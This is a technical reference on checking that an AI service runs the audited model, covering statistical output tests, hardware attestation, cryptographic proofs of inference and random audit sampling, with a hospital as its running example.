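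Some providers return log probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities the model gave to its most likely next tokens. These carry much more information than the chosen token does. But Cai and colleagues found that log probabilities also shifted between two types of NVIDIA chip and between versions of the serving software, even under controlled conditions. They consider log probabilities the strongest purely software-based evidence, but not accurate enough to establish whether a model has been changed. They see more promise in secure hardware.

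Chauvin and colleagues remove much of this noise by averaging repeated readings. Suppose a token's log probability is −1.02, −0.98, −1.01 and −0.99 in one week, and −1.06, −1.03, −1.07 and −1.04 in the next. No single reading is convincing evidence of a change, but the averages are −1.00 and −1.05. The method computes the difference between the two averages for every token the endpoint reports, averages the absolute values of these differences, and uses shuffling to judge whether the result could be due to chance.

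The sensitivity test used 58 altered versions of each of five small models, some of them barely changed. The table shows how often each method gave a randomly chosen altered model a higher score than an unaltered one, and the cost of sampling GPT-4.1 hourly for a year.

| Method | Altered model scored higher | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Log probability tracking | 91.5% | $0.14 |
| Accuracy on 100 algebra questions | 87.8% | $332 |
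| Model Equality Testing | 67.0% | $146 |

The margins of error for the first two overlap, so the clear advantage of log probabilities over the algebra questions is their lower cost. Log probability tracking could also detect the deletion of one in 1,024 weights, while Model Equality Testing was reliable only when half of the weights were gone. It could even detect a single step of retraining. Its main limitation is that only 23% of the endpoints on OpenRouter returned log probabilities.

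Averaging removes random variation but not lasting differences. If a provider moves a model to new chips, the averages may shift permanently, as if the model had changed. Comparing an endpoint with its own earlier readings avoids false alarms caused by differences between the provider's equipment and the verifier's, but the auditor would have to collect the first readings when the endpoint was known to run the registered model.

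Lasting differences also cause false alarms in text tests. Zhu and colleagues compared the same models on two types of chip. At a nominal false alarm rate of 5%, MMD flagged 8% to 14% of these comparisons, and the rank-based test flagged 6% to 9%. MMD flagged a commercial endpoint for Mistral 7B every time because the service left out the space at the start of each answer, which shifted every character by one position. With the space restored, MMD flagged the endpoint 21% of the time.

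Much of this noise would disappear if servers always gave identical outputs for identical inputs. In 2025 the company Thinking Machines Lab proposed changes to the low-level software that stop batch size from affecting the result, but there is little sign that providers have widely adopted them. In a 2026 study by Chauvin and colleagues, 78% of 131 commercial endpoints gave different answers to at least one repeated prompt at temperature 0. Some of that variation could come from differences between servers rather than from batching, but the verifier faces the same problem either way.

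If a provider offered identical outputs for identical inputs, the auditor could store a few hundred answers, and any later difference would show that something had changed. The provider would still need to disclose its chips and software versions, or a legitimate upgrade to either would look like tampering.

### Prompts chosen because their answers change

A small change to a model's weights is much easier to detect with questions where the model gives two answers almost equal probability, because even a tiny change can switch which one it chooses. When the model strongly favours one answer, a small change won't alter its choice.

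Researchers first used this idea on image classifiers, which assign a label such as "stop sign" to a picture. As Hoque, Riya and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Fingerprinting Paradox*, sensitive-sample fingerprinting (2019) adjusts ordinary images so that the classifier's output depends strongly on small changes to its weights. PublicCheck (2022) uses images close to the point where the classifier switches labels. With both methods, the verifier stores the original labels and later checks whether the deployed model still gives them, without needing a live reference model.

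In tests on 270 altered classifiers, the label changed for 13% of the sensitive samples and 29% of the PublicCheck images, compared with 7% of ordinary images. A verifier using either set therefore needs fewer queries to detect a change, as long as the provider answers them honestly.

Two methods from 2025, ESF and RESF, apply the idea to language models. ESF uses the model's internal values to select prompts, so whoever prepares them needs access to the weights. The developer or auditor could prepare the prompts during the examination and store them with the model's answers.

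Chauvin and colleagues found a way to do it without the weights. Their method, B3IT, looks for "border inputs", prompts for which two or more next tokens are tied for first place. The reason these work so well lies in how temperature turns a model's raw scores into probabilities. For two tokens with scores a and b, the probability of the first is:

P(first) = 1/(1 + e^(−(a − b)/T))

If the two scores are equal, the model gives the first answer with a probability of 50% at any temperature above zero. Suppose a little retraining raises the first score by 0.01. At temperature 1, the probability becomes 50.25%, and the verifier would need tens of thousands of answers or more to notice the change. At temperature 0.001, it becomes 99.995%, and a few answers are enough. If one score had been well ahead from the start, the model would give the same answer at that low temperature before and after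 retraining, so the verifier would not detect the change.

To find border inputs, the verifier sends many random one-token prompts three times each at temperature 0 and keeps those that produce more than one answer. It then sends five of these prompts 50 times each and stores the answers. At each later check, it sends the five prompts three times each and compares the answers with the stored ones.

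Three answers to one prompt would be too few. If two tokens are equally likely, an unchanged model has a 1 in 4 chance of giving the same token three times, which looks like a broken tie. The chance of this happening with all five prompts is 1 in 1,024. Hourly checks would still produce eight or nine false alarms a year at that rate. When Chauvin and colleagues monitored commercial endpoints once a day, they counted a change only if it lasted at least four days.

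At GPT-4.1's prices, hourly checks with B3IT would cost about $2.20 a year. In the team's tests, Model Equality Testing cost $67 a year to reach similar accuracy. Border inputs found at one provider were more likely than other inputs to work at another provider of the same model, but this did not hold across different models. An auditor may therefore have to search for new border inputs at each endpoint.

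### Providers that recognise probes

All these tests depend on the provider treating the verifier like any other customer. Cai and colleagues warn that a provider can defeat any check built on fixed, well-known questions, including public benchmarks and "What model are you?" Requests that look unlike normal traffic, such as B3IT's one-token prompts, carry the same risk. The rank-based test uses natural questions to reduce the risk, but Zhu and colleagues haven't tried it against a provider that knows exactly how it works.

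Hoque and colleagues found that a dishonest provider can learn to recognise prompts chosen for their sensitivity, and that these prompts can then be less efficient than ordinary inputs.

The verifier can instead send ordinary inputs, but it needs more of them. In the image experiments, altering the model changed the label it gave to about 7% of ordinary inputs. At that rate, the verifier needs about 143 queries on average (10/0.07) to see ten changes, and 221 to be 95% sure of seeing at least ten.

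Image classifiers normally give the same label each time for the same input, so even one changed label is suspicious. The verifier would need only 42 queries for a 95% chance of seeing one. A language model's answers vary anyway, so waiting for ten changes makes more sense.

The hospital could use real notes with the patients' details removed, and ask questions with short answers, such as whether the note mentions a penicillin allergy. The auditor would record the registered model's answers in advance, keep the questions secret, and use each one only once so that the provider couldn't recognise it later. A weekly check with 221 new questions would need about 11,500 a year, which is practical if software asks them and compares the answers.

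The 7% rate is an average over six kinds of alteration to image classifiers, so the hospital can't assume it applies to a language model. If the provider used a substitute model for only a random fifth of requests, the rate would fall from 7% to 1.4%. The verifier would then need about 714 queries on average to see ten changes, or roughly 1,120 to be 95% sure of seeing at least ten.

The hospital also has to know how often answers change when the service is still running the registered model. If 1% change, ten or more of the 221 answers will differ in only about one in 10,000 checks. If 4% change, ten or more will differ in about 40% of checks, and the test is useless without a higher threshold and more questions. The auditor can measure this rate during the examination by asking the registered model the same questions twice.

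## Hardware that reports which model it has loaded

A change as small as 8-bit quantisation can take an impractical number of questions to detect from a model's answers. A willing provider can offer more direct evidence by running the model on a server whose processor hashes the software it loads and signs the result. With a hash, small changes are no harder to detect than large ones.

Reporting which model is loaded requires a trusted execution environment (TEE), or enclave, which is a part of a computer that the processor isolates from all other software on the machine. The processor encrypts the enclave's memory, so even an administrator with full control of the server shouldn't be able to read or alter its contents. Large models run mostly on graphics processors (GPUs), and NVIDIA's recent GPUs can be part of the enclave. Cai and colleagues consider enclaves the most robust defence against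 providers that swap models in software, but point out that customers must then trust the company that made the chip instead of the provider.

### Following one request

Suppose the provider runs the hospital's model in an enclave. Measurement begins when the server starts. The chip hashes the first program before running it, that program hashes the next, and so on. The chip keeps a running total that software can add to but can't reset.

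The toy hash used earlier (multiply by 31, add the next number, keep the remainder after division by 997) illustrates this. If the firmware, operating system and serving program have the values 4, 9 and 6, the total is 141. If the provider modifies the serving program and its value becomes 7, the total is 142. The provider can't use the modified program to hide the change, because the program's value went into the total before it started running.

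The final total is the measurement. A program in the enclave also creates a pair of keys, one public and one private, and the private key never leaves the enclave. The hospital's software then connects to the server:

1. It sends a challenge, a random number that it has never used before.
2. The chip puts the measurement, the challenge and the enclave's public key in a report and signs it. This signed report is the attestation.
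3. The hospital's software checks the signature against the chip maker's certificates, confirms that the challenge is its own, and compares the measurement with the registry entry.
4. If everything matches, it encrypts the patient's note so that only the enclave can read it, and sends it.

The challenge prevents the provider from reusing an old report, as Google Cloud's *Remote attestation overview* explains. Nevada's inspectors get the same protection by picking a new key for each check, but the slot machine's own software computes the reply. Without the public key, the provider could show the hospital a report from a machine running the verified model and have the hospital send its notes to a different machine.

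The hospital doesn't have to examine the report itself. According to *Remote Attestation*, a guide for business customers of the AI company Cohere, software on the customer's side examines reports from AMD processors, and a service run by Intel examines those from Intel processors. Using Intel's service doesn't add another company to trust, because the customer already relies on Intel for the chip.

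### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Apple uses attestation in Private Cloud Compute (PCC), the servers that handle requests too demanding for the models on an iPhone or Mac. It does this mainly to show that nobody, including its own staff, can read a user's data. To show that, Apple has to establish which software is running, and a registry needs the same information.

According to Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, each server runs only code that Apple has signed and approved for that server. A security processor loads the list of approved code, and nothing can change the list while the server is running. The attestation covers all the code on the server. Apple publishes the measurements in a transparency log and releases the software for researchers to inspect.

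The user's device does the lookup automatically. It encrypts each request so that only servers whose measurements match a release in the log can decrypt it.

The log lists what Apple has published, though, whether or not anyone has examined it. Apple promises to release the software within 90 days of logging it or when the relevant updates become available, whichever is sooner. A device could therefore send data to a server running a release that no outsider has been able to inspect. The hospital's registry, by contrast, would add a release only after an audit.

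It's less clear whether a user can check the model's weights. Apple protects the model files on each server against alteration in the same way as the code, so an intruder shouldn't be able to replace them unnoticed. But in its promise about the log, Apple refers to "all code", not weights. A user may therefore know exactly which software is running but not whether Apple has changed the model.

Researchers face the same difficulty. The tools described in Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* let anyone with a suitable Mac run a release and check the log, but the release runs with demonstration models. Apple also offers up to $100,000 to anyone who finds a way to run code that the attestation doesn't cover.

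Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute*, found a way to send their own questions to the live model behind Private Cloud Compute (PCC), and tested it from December 2025 to early March 2026. Apple announced a new model in January. Although PCC is built around attestation, these outside researchers checked whether its model had changed by repeating some of their earlier requests and comparing the answers. They got the same results.

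### A service that attests open weights

The hospital can get better evidence about the weights if it uses an open model. Tinfoil (2026), a company that runs models in enclaves, built a tool called Modelwrap to prove which weights it is serving. Ordinary attestation doesn't cover the weights because the server loads them from disk after the processor has measured the start-up software.

Modelwrap packs a specific version of a model from Hugging Face into a read-only disk volume and computes a single root hash for it, using a tree of hashes like the one in Rekor. The root hash is in the enclave's configuration, which the attestation does cover. As Tinfoil explains, the operating system checks each piece of the volume against the tree as the serving program reads it. If the volume doesn't match, the enclave rejects it.

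Tinfoil keeps the expected hashes in a public code repository and records the measurements of each release in a transparency log. Its client software checks the server before sending any data. An auditor could examine the same version of the model and put the root hash in the registry.

This account comes from Tinfoil itself, which says that its freshness checks and its feature for pinning a particular release are still in beta. The hospital would want the first to confirm that a report is current, and the second to accept only the release that the auditor examined.

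Attestation can also work for closed models. Cai and colleagues describe a design in which the serving program is open source but the weights stay secret. The program hashes the weights inside the enclave and checks that a given model name always goes with the same hash. If the auditor recorded that hash during the examination, the hospital could later confirm that the weights had not changed, without anyone handing them over.

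### What it costs

Cai and colleagues ran Llama 3 8B on one NVIDIA H100 GPU, with and without a TEE.

| Measure | Requests at once | Without TEE | With TEE | Cost of the TEE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time to first token | 1 | 65 ms | 71 ms | 9% |
| Time to first token | 64 | 68 ms | 79 ms | 16% |
| Tokens per second | 1 | 117 | 99 | 15% |
| Tokens per second | 64 | 971 | 943 | 3% |

The hospital wouldn't notice an extra 11 milliseconds. The provider would care more about the last row, because it serves many customers at once and charges by the token. It would need about 3% more GPUs to do the same work. These figures are for a small model on a single GPU, so they don't cover a large model spread over many GPUs that constantly exchange data.

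A newer system, *PAL*M* (2026), also had modest overhead, adding less than 11% to common operations on an Intel processor with an H100. It does more than the setup Cai and colleagues tested, attesting properties of models and datasets during both training and use, so the two results aren't directly comparable.

Running the service also becomes harder. *The Unofficial Guide to Apple's Private Cloud Compute* (Mortensen, 2025), a talk by the founder of a company that sells a similar service, gives the example of debugging. Engineers lose the remote logins and detailed request logs they normally use to find faults. PCC also makes it difficult to bill individual customers, because it hides who sent each request. The hospital wouldn't need that anonymity, so its provider could avoid the billing problem.

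### Releasing weights only to approved software

Attestation can protect the developer as well as the customer. In a white paper on confidential inference, Anthropic describes systems that keep users' data secret, keep a model's weights secret, or do both.

Suppose the hospital wants to run a closed model on its own computers so that patient notes never leave the building. The developer will want assurance that nobody at the hospital can copy the weights. In September 2026 OPAQUE, a company that runs AI systems in enclaves, released a preview of the Weight Custody Manifest, an open standard meant to provide this assurance.

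The Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure*, an article by an OPAQUE executive, explains how this works. The manifest identifies the weights and lists the measurements of the software that may run them. The developer signs it, along with a custodian who runs the service that releases the decryption key. The hospital receives encrypted weights. When its serving program requests the key, the custodian's service sends a single-use challenge, checks the attestation and compares the measurement with the list. If the measurement is listed, the service encrypts the key so that only that enclave can read it. If the program doesn't regularly renew its permission, it must stop serving the model and delete the key.

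A registry could use this to enforce its findings. With an ordinary lookup, the hospital might ignore a non-match or never run the check, but here a system that doesn't match can't decrypt the weights. If the auditor acted as custodian, it could refuse to sign for any combination of weights and software that it hadn't examined. The standard doesn't establish that approved software is safe. An approved program with a function that exports the weights can still export them after it gets the key.

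The public demonstration tests only the decision to release the key. In *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*, Pogorelec (2026) describes running it. The program released a key for an approved measurement and refused one for a changed measurement, but the run used synthetic evidence, a placeholder key and no enclave. Pogorelec reports that the 91 public tests also use synthetic evidence and don't check GPU attestations. OPAQUE says it has separately run the exchange on an H100 and on AMD and Intel servers.

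### Changes after start-up

A measurement describes software at the moment it loads. Suppose the server starts at eight in the morning with a measurement of 141, and at noon an attacker uses a flaw in the serving program to change the weights in memory. If the hospital asks for a report at five past twelve, the chip will sign the new challenge along with the 141 it recorded at eight, so the hospital can verify that the report is new but can't detect the change from it.

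Such attacks are realistic. Trail of Bits' *PCC* (2024) mentions that since 2021 the security firm has been publishing ways to modify machine-learning software while it runs. One of them swaps a model's weights during loading. An enclave makes this harder, because the server's operator can't directly change its memory from outside. An attacker has to go through the approved software, using either a flaw or an ordinary feature, such as the ability of some serving programs to load an extra set of weights on request. Modelwrap checks what the program reads from the volume, but not what happens to the weights in memory afterwards.

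A server's behaviour can also change while its measurement stays the same if the attestation doesn't cover its settings. Apple's security guide has a chapter on settings and files that Apple can use to manage a PCC server's behaviour between restarts, according to a copy of the guide's contents list on ConductAtlas, a website that tracks changes to companies' documents. Anyone who runs thousands of servers needs something like this.

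PCC reduces the risk by preventing new code from loading while a server is running. The hospital's provider could also restart its servers often, which forces a new measurement. The auditor could check that the serving program cannot replace the weights. Secret probes would still be useful because they test the model currently in memory.

### The chip maker's keys and access to the machine

A valid attestation shows that someone signed it with a genuine chip's key. Anyone who extracts such a key can sign a report containing any measurement, and the signature will still be valid.

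In 2025 several academic teams showed that a person with physical access to a server could defeat the memory protections of Intel and AMD processors. Some of the teams also recovered keys used for attestation. Intel and AMD replied that the protections are not designed to stop physical attacks of this kind.

That limit is reasonable for a customer worried about hackers, but it's less reassuring for the hospital, because the provider it wants to check may own the building where the server is. Also, if the hospital's software accepts reports from all genuine chips, it will accept forged reports signed with a key stolen from any one of them until the maker revokes that key.

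Apple designed PCC assuming that a skilled attacker might physically break into some servers. It takes high-resolution images of the components before sealing each server, and an outside observer monitors the checks when the server reaches the data centre. Devices refuse to use a server without a certificate from this process. Apple also hides who sent each request, so an attacker who controls one server can't direct a particular person's data to it. Hiding the sender protects privacy, but it wouldn't help a hospital detect that one of its provider's servers was running the wrong model.

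In June 2026 Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* announced that some requests would run on Google's servers, with Intel processors and NVIDIA GPUs. Apple keeps a tamper-evident ledger of all the Google hardware involved. For components that could leak data if compromised, the attestation relies on security hardware from at least two independent companies, so one stolen key shouldn't be enough to fake it. Apple planned to phase in the full protections over the summer. An AI registry could similarly enroll particular chips along with the software, so that a key stolen from an unenrolled machine would be useless.

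Customers also have to trust the manufacturer to create and protect the keys properly. Mortensen points out that the evidence would be worthless if, for example, many machines shared the same key. When PCC runs on Apple's own chips, Apple makes the hardware, writes the software, runs the servers and publishes the log. Ernst & Young examined the claims about controls over server setup in Apple's *Management’s Report of Its Assertions on the Effectiveness of Its Controls* (2026), but most customers can't inspect the process themselves.

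France's cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, advises users to be cautious and to adopt the technology only if its benefits outweigh its drawbacks. It also asks providers to make attestation cover everything the protection depends on.

### Software that outsiders can rebuild

A measurement identifies a compiled program, and Nevada relies on a laboratory's assurance that such a program matches its source code. A reproducible build makes that assurance unnecessary, because anyone can compile the published source code and get exactly the same file. OPAQUE says two independent builds of its Weight Custody Manifest software matched across 5,948 files.

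PCC doesn't offer this. Apple has published only part of the source code, and Dittmar and colleagues note that outsiders can't reproduce the builds. In the source code, a server checks the signature on a token that shows the user is allowed to use PCC, but they found that the live servers accepted tokens with the signature blanked out. The check therefore appears to have been switched off. The servers also require a second token, so this doesn't let just anyone in, but a researcher who had read only the source code would have believed the check was running. The version on Google's servers may be easier to examine, since Google Cloud describes the host software underneath it as open source.

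Even if outsiders can rebuild a program, somebody still has to find out what it does. In *The Provenance–Privacy Paradox*, Husain and Nguyen (2026) simulated a PCC-style service that processes photographs and put two versions of its server program in the log. Both returned the same processed photograph, but one kept nothing while the other secretly kept about 48 kilobytes of data from a training step, enough to reconstruct a 64-by-64-pixel copy of the picture almost perfectly.

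Both versions passed every check on all 27 test photographs and returned identical pictures. When Husain and Nguyen removed the second version from the log, the client rejected it. They had approved both programs themselves, so the result followed from the experiment's design, and they don't claim that Apple does anything like this. The experiment still shows why the hospital should accept only measurements that an auditor has enrolled, rather than anything a developer has logged. The audit also has to cover what the server stores and sends elsewhere, because a program that copied patients' notes could still write good summaries.

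### Tying the answer to the machine

The hospital also needs to know that its answer came from the machine described in the report. If its software encrypts each note for the attested enclave and gets the reply through the same protected connection, nobody in between can substitute another answer. This protection fails if a reseller decrypts the note before passing it on, because the reseller could then show the hospital a genuine report from one machine and get the answer from another.

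To prevent this, some services have the enclave sign each answer with a key that the attestation covers. The hospital can then check an answer no matter how many companies handled it, and can keep the signature with the discharge summary as evidence of which system wrote it. The signature should cover the note as well as the answer, or a reseller could attach a genuine answer to the wrong patient's note.

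An approved program can also pass work to other computers. PCC does this, and according to the contents list of Apple's guide, its servers check one another's attestations for the user's device. If the hospital's provider used an approved program that sent difficult notes to an unchecked model elsewhere, the enclave would still sign the replies and all the hospital's checks would pass. An auditor could discover this by examining the program's outgoing connections before enrolling its measurement.

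## Proving that an answer came from the committed model

With attestation, the hospital has to trust a chip maker's keys. A cryptographic proof can replace that trust with a calculation anyone can check. The provider publishes a commitment to its model and later proves that a particular answer came from that model, without revealing the weights. Proving every answer still takes a lot of computation, so IMMACULATE, a system from February 2026, requires proofs for only a random sample of answers.

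### Fixing the model in advance

A provider can commit to a model by combining its weights with a long random number, hashing the result and publishing the hash. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) lists two properties that a commitment needs. It must be binding, so that nobody can later produce a different model that fits it, and hiding, so that the published hash reveals nothing about the model.

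The toy hash from the start of this reference isn't binding, because a provider that published 977 could later claim to have meant either (2, 7, 1, 8, 3) or (2, 7, 1, 7, 34). The random number makes the commitment hiding. Without it, anyone who suspected that the provider was reselling a public model could hash that model and compare the result with the commitment.

The auditor would enrol the commitment as the model's fingerprint. But *Seal, Then Sample* (Lim and Yong, 2026) points out that a commitment binds the provider to certain weights, whatever name it sells them under. The auditor still has to check that these are the weights it examined, either by computing the commitment from the examined weights or by demanding proofs for the answers it got during the examination.

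### Checking a calculation without repeating it

A language model spends most of its effort multiplying large tables of numbers. Lim and Yong describe a simple check for this, which Freivalds published in 1977. Suppose the provider multiplies a table with rows (2, 7) and (1, 8) by one with rows (3, 1) and (2, 5), and reports a result with rows (20, 37) and (19, 41). The verifier picks two random numbers, 4 and 9, and uses them to combine the rows of the result:

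4 × (20, 37) + 9 × (19, 41) = (251, 517)

Combining the rows of the first table in the same way gives (17, 100). Multiplying that row by the second table gives 17 × (3, 1) + 100 × (2, 5), which is also (251, 517), so the result passes. If the provider had reported 36 instead of 37, the first calculation would have given 513 and the check would have failed. The provider can't arrange errors that cancel out, because it doesn't know the random numbers in advance.

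Multiplying two tables with 1,000 rows and columns each takes a billion multiplications by the usual method, while the check takes three million. However, the check requires the verifier to see the weights. Modern proof systems avoid this by applying similar random checks to numbers that the provider has only committed to.

*Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (Scaramuzza, Cordeiro Ferreira and colleagues, 2025) explains how this extends to a whole model. Software rewrites the model as a long series of additions and multiplications. For steps that don't fit this form, the provider proves that each input and output appear together in a fixed table. A proof that reveals nothing except that the claim is true is called a zero-knowledge proof.

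### What it costs to prove every answer

Two systems from November 2026 can prove that an output came from a particular large model. *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (Anthropic, 2026) presents FlashProve, which lets a provider commit to a model and prove that each response came from it. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) reports that FlashProve keeps the weights secret and works on a version of Llama 4 Maverick, which has about 400 billion weights. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) puts FlashProve's proving time per GPU at 71 to 93 times what an ordinary server needs to read the same text.

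By default, a FlashProve proof checks a single token. Solberg adds that a truncated reply still passes as a shorter reply, so the hospital might not notice that a discharge summary was missing its last line, about allergies.

Solberg's own system, Sable, covers every token of the reply and the rule for when to stop. For a 4,096-token request to Qwen2.5-32B, the proof takes 92.5 seconds on one GPU and costs 6.4 cents. For this model, proving took 41 to 50 times as long as the computation, depending on the length and number of the texts. A provider could hardly afford that for every customer, but a hospital might pay 6 cents to check a discharge summary. The proofs aren't zero-knowledge, and about 19,000 of them would reveal the weights, so Sable suits only models whose weights are already public.

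Both systems also require the provider to serve a modified model that uses only whole numbers and fixed rounding rules. A proof needs a calculation with exactly one right result, but on ordinary servers, rounding varies with the chip and the batch. Sable's version of Qwen2.5-32B agreed with the ordinary 16-bit model on the most likely next token 86.3% of the time. On two Qwen3 models, scores on standard knowledge and maths tests stayed within 1.7 percentage points of the original. The auditor would have to examine the whole-number version, as it would a quantised copy.

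### How IMMACULATE audits a sample

Guo, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *IMMACULATE*, let the provider keep its ordinary software. The system works in four steps:

1. The provider publishes a commitment to the full-precision version of its model.
2. While answering a request, the provider's software records the values behind each choice the model makes, such as the next token. It sends a commitment to these records along with the answer. The records take up about a kilobyte per token, even for the largest open models.
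3. The auditor sends requests that look like any other customer's. Only after receiving an answer does it reveal who it is and ask for a proof.
4. The provider recomputes the answer with the committed model and proves how far the recorded values are from the recomputed ones.

Rounding could make even an honest provider's answer diverge from the recomputed one, which could ruin the comparison in the fourth step. So the recomputation has to follow the tokens that the provider sent. At each one, the proof measures the total variation distance between the recorded and recomputed probabilities for the next token.

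Rounding rarely moves the probabilities far. The table shows how often the distance was more than 0.1. The smaller substitutes were Llama 3 8B and Qwen3 14B.

| Registered model | Honest 16-bit service | 8-bit copy | Smaller model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 0.017% | 1.7% | 11% |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.17% | 4.8% | 28% |
| Qwen3 30B-A3B | 0.074% | 5.5% | not tested |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 0.0066% | 1.6% | not tested |

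The auditor flags an answer if too many of its tokens exceed a set distance. In Guo and colleagues' tests, this caught 42% to 99% of the answers from a smaller model, depending on the models and the questions, but only 1.3% to 10.3% of the answers from 8-bit copies. It flagged none of the answers from the committed model. The team estimates a false alarm rate of less than 1 in 100,000, but this is an extrapolation from only thousands of answers.

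The proof also covers the number of tokens billed. Providers often charge for hidden reasoning, and a customer who sees only the final text can't tell whether the count is accurate. Guo and colleagues argue mathematically that their method would detect a padded count, but they didn't test this separately.

Keeping the records slowed the service by at most 1%. Each proof took 400 to 900 times as long as the original answer, but this matters little if the auditor asks for few proofs. In the prototype, the "proof" was a recomputation inside an enclave on an ordinary processor, so the verifier still had to trust that chip's attestation. A zero-knowledge proof could replace the recomputation, but it would take much more computation.

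### How many audits are enough

Suppose 5% of the answers come from another model and an audit always detects a substituted answer. Each random audit has a 95% chance of picking an answer from the committed model, so the chance that 60 audits all do is 0.95⁶⁰, or about 4.6%. Sixty audits therefore have about a 95% chance of finding at least one substituted answer. This result is the same whether the provider serves a thousand answers a day or a billion, so auditing a large service can take little computation.

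The auditor needs more audits if each one catches a substituted answer only some of the time. At the 42% detection rate, about 140 audits give the same 95% chance. At 1.3%, the lowest rate for 8-bit copies, about 4,600 audits are needed.

Guo and colleagues suggest about 3,000 audits a day, with an alarm if more than three answers are flagged that day. If the estimated false alarm rate is right, an honest provider would set off the alarm on fewer than one day in ten million. A provider that cheated on 10% of requests would set it off on about 35% of days, even if an audit of a cheating answer caught it only 1% of the time. Its chance of getting through a month without an alarm would be about two in a million.

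These audits measure a provider's overall conduct. If one summary in 10,000 came from another model, 60 audits would almost certainly miss it. A hospital worried about a particular summary could ask for a proof of that one, as long as the provider still had the records.

The alternative is to check a small part of the computation behind every answer. Lim and Yong divide the computation of Llama 2 70B into 163 pieces and prove five of them, two that are always checked and three chosen at random. The proof took 21 minutes. If one of the other 161 pieces is false, a single audit has a 1.9% chance of checking it. If the same piece is false every time, it takes 160 audits to have a 95% chance of checking it at least once.

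Song's design also checks random pieces of the computation, but it allows for rounding, so the provider can keep its usual software. It commits the provider to the hidden system prompt as well, which matters for the kind of tampering in DIB-Bench. At the default setting, a provider could get just under half of the computation wrong in every answer and still pass. Lowering that tolerance to 10% would make the proofs take about 6.6 times as much work.

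### If the provider knows which answers will be audited

These figures hold only if the provider can't tell an audit from an ordinary request. A provider that could tell might run the registered model for audits and a cheaper one for everyone else. Every proof would then be valid, however many audits were run. If the provider recognised 54 of the 60 audits, the other six could still catch it, but the chance of catching it would fall from 95% to 26%.

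IMMACULATE's auditor therefore stays anonymous until the answer and the commitment to its records have arrived. By then, the provider can't switch to the registered model for that answer or invent better records. The hospital could go further and pick 60 summaries at random from those it had already received that week, so the provider would have no special requests to recognise.

The choice of which pieces of an answer to check needs the same protection. Many proof systems make this choice using a hash of the provider's own commitments, so that anyone can repeat the check later. Lim and Yong warn that a provider could then discard unfavourable results and try again. Each attempt took 12.5 milliseconds in their test on a small model. They propose recording a single commitment per request before drawing a random number that the provider can't influence.

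A provider may also refuse to produce a proof, or blame a technical fault for not having one. If the auditor dropped those cases, the provider could avoid ever failing an audit, so a missing proof should count against the provider.

Guo and colleagues assume that a dishonest provider cheats only to save or make money, and on at least 10% of requests. These assumptions fit a company cutting costs better than they fit someone who wants to change what the model writes about one drug.

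### AuthPrint and the verifier's secret

*AuthPrint* (Yao and Juarez, 2025) checks whether an image came from an audited image generator. The provider doesn't have to produce proofs or keep records, but it must let the verifier query the real model during the examination.

The verifier secretly picks some pixel positions, 32 for example, and trains a neural network to predict the values at those positions from the whole image. The network learns how pixels relate to one another in the audited model's images. When a user later submits an image, the verifier compares the predicted values with the actual ones. Small errors mean that the image probably came from the audited model, while larger ones suggest a substitute. The user learns only whether the image passed.

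With StyleGAN2, a generator of faces, AuthPrint accepted 95% of genuine images and none from four differently trained versions of the model. However, it also accepted many images from a 6-bit copy, even though their quality had clearly dropped. With Stable Diffusion, which generates images from text descriptions, it wrongly accepted more than 80% of images from older versions when the descriptions varied widely. When every image used the same detailed description, it wrongly accepted less than 5%.

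Yao and Juarez then simulated a provider that altered a substitute model's images to get them accepted. The provider fooled two other detectors every time but never fooled AuthPrint. They think it would probably have succeeded if it had known the pixel positions or had full access to the network.

| | IMMACULATE | AuthPrint |
|---|---|---|
| Whom users must trust | The auditor, and the chip maker if the proof runs in an enclave | The verifier |
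| What the provider keeps secret | The weights | The weights |
| What the verifier keeps secret | Which requests are audits, until the answers arrive | The pixel positions and the trained network, for as long as the entry is in use |
| What a pass shows | Few of the provider's answers come from another model | This image looks like the audited model's work |

An employee like Harris could sell the list of upcoming audits or AuthPrint's secret. A leaked list compromises only the audits on it, but a leak of AuthPrint's secret compromises the registry entry, and the verifier then has to choose new positions and train a new network, which took about 240 GPU-hours in the largest experiment. A full zero-knowledge proof avoids this risk because anyone can check it without holding a secret.

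AuthPrint has no formal guarantee. Like the statistical tests on text, it can give a regulator a reason to investigate, and it works even if a provider refuses to do more than answer requests.

### When the examination itself is unsound

Even a perfect proof shows only that the hospital's answer came from the model in the registry. Luck and colleagues found that a model can be correctly committed, pass an audit it should have failed, and then behave badly in use.

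The proposed remedy is to have the provider commit to its model first. The auditor then draws fresh test data, independent of both the model and its training data, and the provider proves how the committed model performs on it. This works for the same reason as random audits, because the provider must commit to its model before it can know the questions.

Luck and colleagues also calculate how much data this takes. If the auditor tests n random cases and allows a margin of δ, the chance of wrongly passing or wrongly failing a model is at most:

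2e^(−2nδ²)

Suppose the registry requires models to make a medication error in at most 5% of summaries. The auditor tests 10,000 fresh notes with a margin of two percentage points, and passes the model if at most 7% of the summaries contain errors. The formula gives 0.0007, so a model with a true error rate of 5% or less has a less than 1 in 1,000 chance of failing, and one with a rate above 9% has a less than 1 in 1,000 chance of passing. Between those rates, the model may pass or fail. Halving the margin requires four times as many notes.

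At Sable's price of 6.4 cents each, 10,000 proofs would cost $640. Finding 10,000 notes that the provider has never seen, and paying clinicians to check the summaries, would cost far more. The auditor also can't reuse the notes for the next version, because the provider may have learned them from the first audit.

The registry entry should record when the provider made the commitment and when the auditor drew the data. If both dates are in a transparency log, the hospital can check that they are in the right order.

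The guarantee covers only the average error rate on cases like those in the sample. If one note in 1,000 is for a methotrexate patient, a model that got the dose wrong in all of those notes would raise its error rate by only a tenth of a percentage point, so the auditor would have to test them separately.
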